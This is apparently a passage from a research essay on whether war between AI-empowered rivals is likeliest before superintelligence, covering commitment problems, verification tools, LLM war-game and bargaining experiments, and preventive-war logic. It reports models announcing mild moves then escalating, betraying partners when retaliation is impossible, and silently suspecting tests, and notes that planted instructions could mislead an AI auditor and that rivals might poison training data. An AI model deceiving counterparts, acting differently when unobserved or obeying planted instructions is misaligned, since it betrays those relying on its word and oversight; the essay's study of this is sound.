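The rivals could also agree to slow down together, but each would need to know that the other had really slowed down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI development without such assurance, because slowing down alone could put them at a strategic disadvantage. This is a smaller problem than verifying a full merger, since it is easier to check whether a rival is training a new AI than to check what goals its AI has.

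### How partial progress can do harm

Clifton warns that improvements in commitment or disclosure may not always make war less likely. Perfect abilities might remove both of Fearon's main causes of war, but small gains could increase the damage from conflict. For example, parties that can make more credible threats may make them more often.

Suppose a party can threaten its rival with an automatic weapon that may fire if the rival refuses a demand. The rival would lose 0.10 by giving in and 0.30 if attacked. If the weapon has a 20 percent chance of working, the rival's expected loss from refusing is 0.06, so it refuses. Threats are then useless, and nobody makes them. Now suppose better engineering raises the chance to 50 percent. The expected loss from refusing rises to 0.15, so most rivals give in, but 30 percent refuse on principle. If the owner does not lose too much when the weapon fires,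 threats have become profitable, and 15 percent of them (0.3 × 0.5) end in an attack. If the owner could also tell in advance which rivals would refuse, it would not threaten them, and the attacks would stop.

The example shows only that this pattern is possible. For the general claim, Clifton cites internal modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which outsiders cannot assess. However, the risk is greater if AI systems' first commitment tools are simple automatic devices, which suit threats better than treaties.

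Better information can also backfire. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an AI harms the party it is trying to help. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that does not know the defender's strength chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. In each pair of payoffs below, the defender's comes first.

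| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without more information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

The outcome changes if an AI knows the defender's strength, wants to help the defender and can publish proof of what it knows. If the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker knows this, so when the AI publishes nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises only from 1.5 to 2.5.

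The harm in this game arises because the AI cannot commit in advance to staying silent, not because it makes a mistake. Such a commitment would restore the original outcome. Both sides could also be better off if a weak defender could pay the attacker to settle for a minor attack, since before the payment the defender would gain 12 and the attacker would give up only 1. But the attacker would have to bind itself not to take the payment and launch the major attack anyway. So if AI systems learn to disclose information before they learn to make commitments, the new ability could leave some of them worse off.

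Advising the defender in private does not always avoid the problem. In another game from Mattsson and colleagues, private advice lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2 because the attacker anticipates the advice and changes its move. But in another of their examples, an AI raises the defender's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.75 by revealing only selected facts, while revealing everything would not help. Their proofs establish that advice can hurt the defender, but they do not show that such cases are common.

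### Would gradual progress give enough warning?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about how coordination will develop. In response to the worry that AIs will coordinate so well that they merge into a single agent that humans could not control, he argued that the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and will not be close to unlimited at the start. A critic replied that it does not have to be, since AIs that improve gradually could still end up acting as one agent. Barnett answered that gradual change would make the problem much easier to handle, because people would see power concentrating, notice the harms before they became extreme, and pull back if the downsides were too great.

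Barnett also expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. In this view, law, compromise and trade can still keep the peace, because even the very powerful usually lose less by working within a legal system than by going to war.

This forecast still leaves a risk of war between AIs. If AIs take control while their ability to coordinate is still far from perfect, they will be making the most important decisions during the transitional period, before they can make verified, binding agreements. Peace would then depend on law and trade, which have long allowed people to cooperate without reading each other's minds.

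That reply is strong within a country, because courts can punish a company whose AI breaks a contract, and many small disputes give people a chance to fix what goes wrong before a large one. It is weaker between rival states, because no court can force either of them to keep a promise about its most powerful weapons. Experience with small deals may also be misleading. Leskelä points out that if the stakes rise over time, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, however they plan to act later. A hundred kept trade agreements would therefore be limited evidence that an AI would keep an arms treaty when breaking it could let the AI eliminate its rival. If partial progress in the ability to make commitments can increase the damage from conflict, slow progress could also prolong the period in which that damage is greater.

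### AI as inspector and mediator

The case for an early danger would be much weaker if AI made treaties easier before it made war more dangerous. Some treaties may not need much new technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, finds that states could verify many agreements about AI without speculative advances, even on pessimistic assumptions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often replace them. Although such inspections would not let two AIs bind themselves, they could let the AIs' owners slow down together, which would be enough to escape the race in the earlier example.

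It is harder to verify how an AI will behave than to verify what kind of missile a country has. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this case with AI. Nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable measurement reveals in advance that an AI will do something harmful. Interpretability research does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

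AI itself might serve as a confidential inspector. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI auditor inside secure hardware reads one party's private files and answers another party's questions. The auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In a test on the code behind 21 computer science papers, it could distinguish code that matched a paper's description from code that did not. Each answer reveals at most 2 bits of information, so a session of 40 questions leaks at most 80 bits, too few to give away a 256-bit encryption key. But some military secrets contain much less information. In the earlier example, Country 2's weak point was in one of two places, so a single answer could reveal it.

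Both parties must also trust the hardware, and the more capable version of the auditor sends some of the private data to an outside AI company. A dishonest party could plant instructions in its files to mislead the auditor. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such instructions out, and relies on a cryptographic record that would expose the trick later. The threat of later exposure might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it probably wouldn't deter a state that expects to win a war.

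Mathematics also limits what parties can prove while keeping a secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that such proofs are impossible in general when the claim depends on outside measurements or human judgments. For instance, a company may want to prove that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test, but nobody else can order the test without learning the molecule's structure. A state trying to prove the strength of a secret weapon could face the same difficulty. The proof becomes possible if the laboratory digitally signs its results, but everyone must then trust the laboratory. Two rival states would need a tester that both trusted with their weapons.

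AI has made clearer progress in verifying software. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built programs that check the answers of other, untrusted programs, and wrote machine-checked proofs that these checkers work. No human reviewed the code, and one of the checkers was as fast as the fastest unverified alternative. Similar methods could help rivals confirm that treaty-monitoring software meets its specification. They would still have to write the right specification, because even a perfect proof offers no protection against a form of cheating that the specification leaves out.

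AI might also help parties find a settlement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) set up 164 online disputes over a basketball jersey between a human seller and an AI playing the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an inexperienced human mediator, and the rest had none. The AI mediator reduced the sellers' negative emotions and suggested trade-offs at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. Still, 47 percent of its disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 54 percent without a mediator and 58 percent with a human one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The mediators also knew how much each side cared about each issue, which rival states would often hide.

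In *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, Forethought is hopeful about coordination tools but acknowledges that high-stakes negotiation needs more security than is possible today. Even with a neutral AI mediator, parties would sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want. Forethought also expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business. Weapons are easier to adopt because a military can do so on its own, while a verification tool does little for peace until both rivals accept it.

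## How do current AI systems behave in simulated crises and negotiations?

Today's large language models are the closest existing examples of capable but flawed agents. They can plan, bluff and read code, but they cannot yet prove their intentions to one another. Researchers have had them lead fictional countries in simulated nuclear crises, and have tested how they bargain, use contracts and interpret each other's programs.

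### Nuclear crises between language models

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes war games that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. Language models led eight invented nations, and all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne built a longer game with more room for reasoning and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced their intentions, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

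The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne had ranked by severity. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender, and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures. The last ten were nuclear, from an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. The side that took the more severe action in a turn gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

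In 95 percent of the games, all except GPT-5.2's game against itself, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Three games ended in full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose this deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe nuclear action, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war.

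The models rarely backed down. None of them chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing, and they returned to pre-crisis positions in only 6.9 percent of their choices. After one side took any nuclear step, the other de-escalated in the next turn only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its most severe action was typically to move tactical nuclear weapons forward in open-ended games and to threaten the enemy's cities in games with a deadline. One scenario awarded a whole mining concession to whichever side held more territory after 15 turns. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In its reasoning, it described using nuclear weapons as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic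 defeat".

GPT-5.2's opponents did not expect it to escalate. Near the end of one 12-turn game, Claude had a commanding lead and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. Both models had seen the same record of moves but interpreted it differently, which is the kind of disagreement that Fearon set aside as bounded rationality. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which threatened the country's survival, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

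Payne also ran scenarios in which one country was rising and the other declining. Every game included reasoning about acting before the balance of power shifted, which is the logic of preventive war. But the instructions had suggested much of this reasoning. In one game, Claude justified an aggressive opening by noting that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". The games therefore show that models will act on this reasoning when the prompt suggests it, but provide little evidence about whether they would produce it unprompted.

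The models' announcements matched their actions about 70 percent of the time. Claude's announcements matched 84 percent of its milder actions, but 60 to 70 percent of its more severe actions went beyond what it had announced. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, which Leskelä warned about in agents that behave honestly while the stakes are low. But part of the pattern would appear even without such a strategy, because sorting moves by the action taken puts every surprise escalation among the severe ones and makes announcements look less reliable there.

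### How much the rules explain

Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the game's rules make it less puzzling. Unlike war in Fearon's model, the fighting destroyed none of the prize. It wore down both armies, but territory decided who won, and one side's gain in territory was the other's loss. Two models playing only to win therefore had no division of the territory that both would prefer to continuing the contest. They also had no way to make a binding agreement, and a concession only gave ground to the opponent. The game shows how readily the models escalate when escalation helps them win, but not whether they would reject a settlement that was better for both.

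The simulated accidents could also only escalate the conflict. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an internet forum, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games. Real accidents can also start wars, but accidents imposed by the game are not evidence about a model's judgment.

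A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The study varied which country the model was advising and repeated every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the options were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its responses and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

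Some of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, and the two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of such games would include at least one. A 9 percent chance per decision would produce Payne's figure. Likewise, even a small chance of disaster in each crisis would add up over a transitional period with many crises.

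Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which helps narrow down the cause of the remaining gap. To some scenarios, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. As a result, the share of GPT-5.2's answers that threatened or used nuclear force rose by only 4.2 percentage points, so alarming wording alone seems unlikely to explain what the model did in Payne's games. The long contest, with its deadlines and reward for the more severe action, probably mattered more.

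The models' answers to the same crisis question also varied between runs. All five runs agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A rival that tested a copy of such a model only once could easily misjudge what it would do in a crisis. To forecast its behavior, the rival would have to estimate how often the model makes each choice.

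More encouragingly, some apparent refusals to cooperate in the benchmark may reflect a lack of suitable terms. When Jensen and colleagues offered only a choice between cooperating with an arms control agreement and refusing, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 refused about 70 percent of the time. In a smaller test, the models could also reject both options and propose something else. They did so in 14 of 24 responses, each time offering to cooperate on certain conditions.

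*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' escalation to the texts they are trained on. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to wind down a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these texts learns a distorted picture of how leaders behave. Panda and Reddie conclude that war games between language models provide data on language models, not on human crises.

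This criticism weakens the early-danger claim less than it weakens claims about human leaders, because the early-danger claim needs data on language models. An AI that advised a real government would have learned from the same texts, but it would not have the same instructions. In the instructions, Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and in one scenario told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive. A model that follows such instructions may only be playing a character well.

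### Bargains that one side can walk away from

The most direct test of the commitment problem is a business deal in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which used two much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as buyers and sellers. The seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer's needs, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Because the product is worth nothing to anyone else, the buyer can offer almost nothing once the seller has spent the money, and the seller does better to accept than to refuse. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product.

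Without a contract, the buyer gets the basic product nearly free and gains about $10,000, while the seller gains nothing. If the buyer could bind itself to pay $11,000 for an adapted product, the seller would gain $3,000 and the buyer $11,000, leaving both better off. Failing to reach such a deal is a bargaining failure in the same sense as a war. A state that has to disarm first under a treaty is in the seller's position, because it gives up its weapons before it knows whether the other side will keep its promise.

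Yao and colleagues compared several contracts. One gave the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruled out any other sale. Another also let the buyer ignore the option and make its own offer, which left the seller with no real protection. The human figures below come from an earlier lab experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
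|---|---|---|
| **None** | 41.5% | 0% |
| **Option the buyer can bypass** | 67.2% | 0% |
| **Binding option** | 90.9% | 100% |

The AI sellers invested in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the games with the weaker contract or no contract. The pattern hardly changed when Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize profit. The sellers' caution was justified, because new buyer agents offered at most $1,000 when asked to make an offer for an adapted product worth $22,000.

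This is the clearest experimental support for one part of the early-danger argument. Clifton suggested that early AI systems might be little better than humans at solving commitment problems. Without a binding contract, these models did considerably worse than people, some of whom risked trusting the other side to be fair, but with one they did slightly better than people. If AI systems handled arms agreements the same way, binding deals would matter more to them than to human negotiators, and the period before such deals were available would be correspondingly worse. The comparison is rough, because the human experiment used different procedures, and the game was a single encounter between strangers.

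### Whether stronger models reach better settlements

Real rivals often meet more than once and may have other institutions to rely on. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several such institutions with six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model to maximize its own points and scored the results from 0, where everyone defects, to 100, where everyone cooperates. In games played once without any institution, the models averaged 7.

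The average rose to 80 when the models could propose and sign contracts that automatically moved points between them based on what each did. It rose to about 70 when they could hand their decision to a trusted mediator, and to 59 when they played the same partner repeatedly. When their partners changed but they could see each partner's record, it rose to only 23 or 32, depending on how much of the record was available. Repetition needs no outside enforcement, so the models could do better even without binding deals. But a ruinous war is closer to a game played once, since the loser may never get a chance to retaliate.

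The older GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated without an institution, about half the time in most games. Yet it earned the fewest points of any model when contracts or mediators were available, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash did especially well. The stronger models made better use of institutions that rewarded cooperation, but did not reach better outcomes without them. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others. Cooperation became almost universal with contracts, mediators or repeated play, and nearly disappeared without any institution. Competition might therefore favor agents that can make deals, as Dai expected, but only once there is a way to make them.

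Whether newer models cooperate more or less than their predecessors varies by developer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 51,906 trials with 25 models across 38 games, many of which lasted several rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while people cooperate about 37 percent of the time in one-shot games. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did, so training choices seem to matter more than capability.

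A model that cooperates often on average may still betray the other player when it can do so safely. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when the other player could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Gemini's pattern is more worrying for arms control, because an attack that would destroy the other side would also leave it unable to retaliate.

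Better reasoning has not reliably prevented dangerous choices either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which it did not reduce deception or catastrophic actions. Training can also make models too agreeable. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five leading models conducted 15,000 negotiations between buyers and sellers, and the paper attributes their failures to training that rewards fluent, agreeable answers. An AI that agrees too easily might avoid some conflicts, but its owners would have reason to replace it with one that bargains harder.

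### Models that read each other's programs

Cooperation through program equilibrium requires agents to understand each other's code, which was once very difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code, but analyzing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

Language models are much better at predicting a program's behavior from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84 percent of the time when they scrambled almost every name in the code. However,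 the strategies came from a public code library, and nobody had written them to deceive a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Before each new match, the agents could read the opponent's previous program and revise their own. Some had instructions to avoid exploiting others, some to deceive when it helped, and some to score as many points as possible. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents instructed only to maximize points displaced both other types.

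Reading the opponent's code did not reliably lead to cooperation, even though the programs were short and completely open to inspection. The programs also used the opponent's code much less after the first match, because the agents could learn more easily from what had already happened. Rivals in an unprecedented crisis would have no such record, and they would need to understand minds far larger than these programs.

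### What would count for or against an early danger

These models had nothing to lose. A model might escalate freely because it knows that no one will die, or hold back because it suspects a test. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that models sometimes suspect this without saying so. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results.

The experiments are still relevant, because AI systems already influence decisions like these. Payne notes that militaries use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and Yao and colleagues point to Meta's Muse, which negotiates for its users. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an AI can still shape the options those humans consider.

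A better test would combine features that these studies examined separately. Fighting would destroy value for both sides, so some settlements would leave both better off than fighting, and each side would know things about its own strength that the other didn't. Researchers would vary the tools the sides had for inspecting each other and committing to agreements, and repeat the games with successive generations of models.

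The early-danger claim would be best supported if capable models often fought without these tools and almost always settled with them. The experiment by Yao and colleagues already found this pattern for commitment in trade, but it didn't involve secrets or violence. The claim would also be supported if weak or partial tools led to more fighting than no tools at all, as Clifton feared.

The claim would be much weaker if newer models regularly settled without binding agreements, even when one successful betrayal could decide the game. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in the last round is slight evidence that training could produce such models, although rivals would still need a reason to believe they were facing one. If models kept fighting even with reliable inspection and binding agreements, that would weaken a different part of the argument, because the danger would then outlast the transitional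 period.

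## Do rapid shifts in power give states or AI systems a reason to attack early?

The models in Payne's war games reasoned about striking before the balance of power turned against them, partly because their instructions prompted them to. Expecting such a shift might also lead real leaders to start a preventive war, even if both sides knew everything about each other's strength.

### How decline leads to war

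Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize from then on, and each side suffers a one-time loss of 0.2. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to A. But B is growing stronger, and by tomorrow A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2.

To avoid war, B can offer A at most the whole prize today, which is worth 1. Tomorrow, a war would be worth 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 to A, so B could take everything and A would gain nothing by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to A, less than the 1.2 it would get from attacking today, so A attacks.

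This war is a bargaining failure, because both sides would prefer a deal that gave A the whole prize today and 0.4 of it tomorrow. Under that deal A would get a total of 1.4 and B would get 0.6, while the war is worth only 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to B. B can offer the deal but can't bind itself to keep it, and A knows that by tomorrow it won't be able to credibly threaten war if B breaks its promise. Inspecting B's weapons wouldn't help, because A already knows how strong B is and will be.

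If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, war tomorrow would be worth 0.3 to A, and B would have to offer at least that much to avoid it. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to A, so A would settle. A would prefer war today only if its chance were going to fall below 0.4. These figures assume that B dictates tomorrow's terms. If the two sides instead split the savings from avoiding tomorrow's war equally, A would get 0.2 tomorrow even if its chance fell to 0.2, and war today would be no better for A than peace.

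A smaller decline is enough to cause war if the winner would keep the prize for longer. If the prize lasted for ten periods instead of two, war today would be worth 6.8 to A. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.70 to 0.66 by the second period, peace would be worth 1 + (0.66 × 9 − 0.2) = 6.74, so A would fight over a loss of only 4 percentage points. But if the same loss took two periods, with A's chance at 0.68 after the first, peace would be worth 6.92 and A would settle. A slower decline gives B more time to compensate A, because B can offer only what it controls at the time.

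### How quickly AI could shift the balance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how such a fast shift could happen. A country could develop an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, run 10,000 copies of it, and have them design the next generation without human help. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year. A rival that could have adjusted to a gradual decline over ten years would then face the same decline in one year.

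The claim that conflict is most likely before superintelligence depends in large part on the possibility that rapid shifts in power give states or AI systems a reason to attack early. Power should shift fastest while AI systems are speeding up their own development, and more slowly once that process runs into physical or other limits. If so, the incentive for preventive war would be strongest while superintelligence is still being developed, when the parties can't yet make the binding promises that would remove that incentive.

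However, a country's military power may grow much more slowly than its AI systems' abilities. Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An AI might have a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, but people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of design questions and train units to use the drones. These delays would spread the shift in power over more time, and in the example a slower shift keeps A at peace.

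Leaders act on the shift in power they expect, which may be larger than the real one. In the same collection, the defense analyst Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual rate of progress. Delays in building weapons would therefore not reassure a government that believed its rival was about to become unbeatable. Mueller adds that the leading country might also attack to keep others from catching up.

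The contributors to the collection disagree about whether it would be better for this period to pass quickly. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long stretch of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads competitors to neglect safety and may convince a state that it must strike first.

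Each argument fits one of Fearon's causes of war. A short transition leaves less time for wars caused by private information, but it worsens the commitment problem because the same shift in power happens in fewer months. Transparency doesn't necessarily prevent war. In the two-period example, A attacks because it knows exactly how power will shift.

### Sabotage as a substitute for war

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to act before they lose the chance, and they point to Cold War precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. But neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both became nuclear powers, so these cases show both that the temptation to attack early exists and that governments can resist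 it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe options that begin far below open war. A state could spy on a rival's AI project, then have insiders or hackers secretly corrupt its training data or degrade its training runs. They compare this sabotage with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. If that failed, the state could openly attack data centers' cooling systems or the power plants nearby, then the data centers themselves, and finally targets unrelated to AI.

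"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the vulnerability of AI projects to sabotage could keep the peace. If every state knows that rivals will disable any project that threatens to dominate them, no state has much reason to start one. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state could try to protect its data centers by building them underground, but construction would take three to five times as long as usual and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals would have years to sabotage the site before it opened.

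In the two-period example, A could use sabotage to slow B's rise. Suppose this reduced A's payoff by 0.05 but kept its chance of winning tomorrow at 0.5 instead of 0.2. If B still made concessions today to avoid war, A would expect 1.25, which is more than the 1.2 it could get from war. Sabotage can therefore prevent a war if it takes few resources, works, and does not provoke retaliation. It is doubtful that a strike on a nuclear power's data centers would meet the last two conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to improve their cyberattacks so they have less need for missiles.

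Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this deterrent, if it works, may also delay superintelligence. The delay could be valuable for safety research. But unless the parties used the time to develop ways of making binding agreements, it would also lengthen the transitional period, during which each side would have to keep deciding whether a rival's project had gone too far.

### Why leaders may still not attack

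China might be the side in decline. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States built superintelligence. Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power. A government that believed this would have a strong motive to act early, though that motive alone would not be enough to start a war.

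*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons why leaders might not attack early. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program, and experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could do so. Both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless. Spies might also keep any lead short by stealing the leading country's advances.

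Uncertainty can restrain A in the two-period example, too. Suppose A isn't sure that B's AI project will succeed. If the project fails, A's chance of winning tomorrow stays at 0.7, and peace is worth 1.5 to A in total. If the project succeeds, peace is worth 1.0. A attacks only if it thinks success is more than 60 percent likely. With an even chance of success, peace would be worth 1.25, and A would wait.

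That protection could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Such evidence might raise A's estimate from 50 to 90 percent in a few weeks. If leaders ignore superintelligence until it is close, they may reach the tipping point suddenly, with little time to negotiate.

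Rival states could also disagree about who was ahead. Satellites can count missiles and aircraft, but AI capabilities can't be counted that way, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing measurements as imprecise and often wrong. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons. Both sides could then expect to win, so private information would add to the danger from a shifting balance of power. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could combine these dangers.

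Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see little public sign that China is trying to get there first, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. If they are right, neither side yet has much reason to expect the sudden decline that would justify an attack. But they warn that China might start racing if American leaders keep insisting that it already is.

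### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon argues against panic on the grounds that advanced AI would not remove a rival's ability to destroy cities with nuclear weapons, which doesn't require defeating the opposing army first. North Korea has a population 7 percent the size of that of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made one country vastly richer, that country still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

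To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defense against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, with no realistic way to test the whole plan beforehand. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chance of success, and the defender could make the task harder by adding decoys.

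The weaker side would also have time to respond. It could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or keep missile submarines in a large inland lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory. Russia developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently partly in response to American missile defense. Cyberattacks could disable command systems for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

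In the two-period example, a secure nuclear force raises the cost of war and also limits how much A can lose. If war cost each side 0.5 instead of 0.2, attacking today would be worth 0.9 to A, so A would accept peace even if it expected nothing tomorrow. The limit on A's losses matters more when the prize lasts longer. Suppose the prize lasts for ten periods and A expects to lose everything after the first. War would then have to cost A more than 6, or six periods' worth of the prize, to deter an attack. If nuclear weapons guaranteed that A could keep half the prize in each later period, a cost of more than 1.5 would be enough.

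Fearon still sees risks in this period. If AI improved one side's prospects in a first strike, the other might build more weapons or adopt riskier launch procedures. He thinks a planned attack in calm times is unlikely, but that the danger is greater in an intense crisis, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike. AI could also help a state seize territory that its rival would not risk a nuclear war to defend. His example is better missile targeting in a Chinese attack on Taiwan, although he guesses that AI will favor defenders overall.

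Rendall and colleagues reply that people trying to work out whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument is stronger for the less capable systems of the transitional period, which would have to work with sensors, missiles and submarines much like today's. But a state that fears what its rival's superintelligence could do later has a reason to attack during the transition. Fearon's argument would prevent such a war only if that state's leaders believed it.

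### Promising restraint

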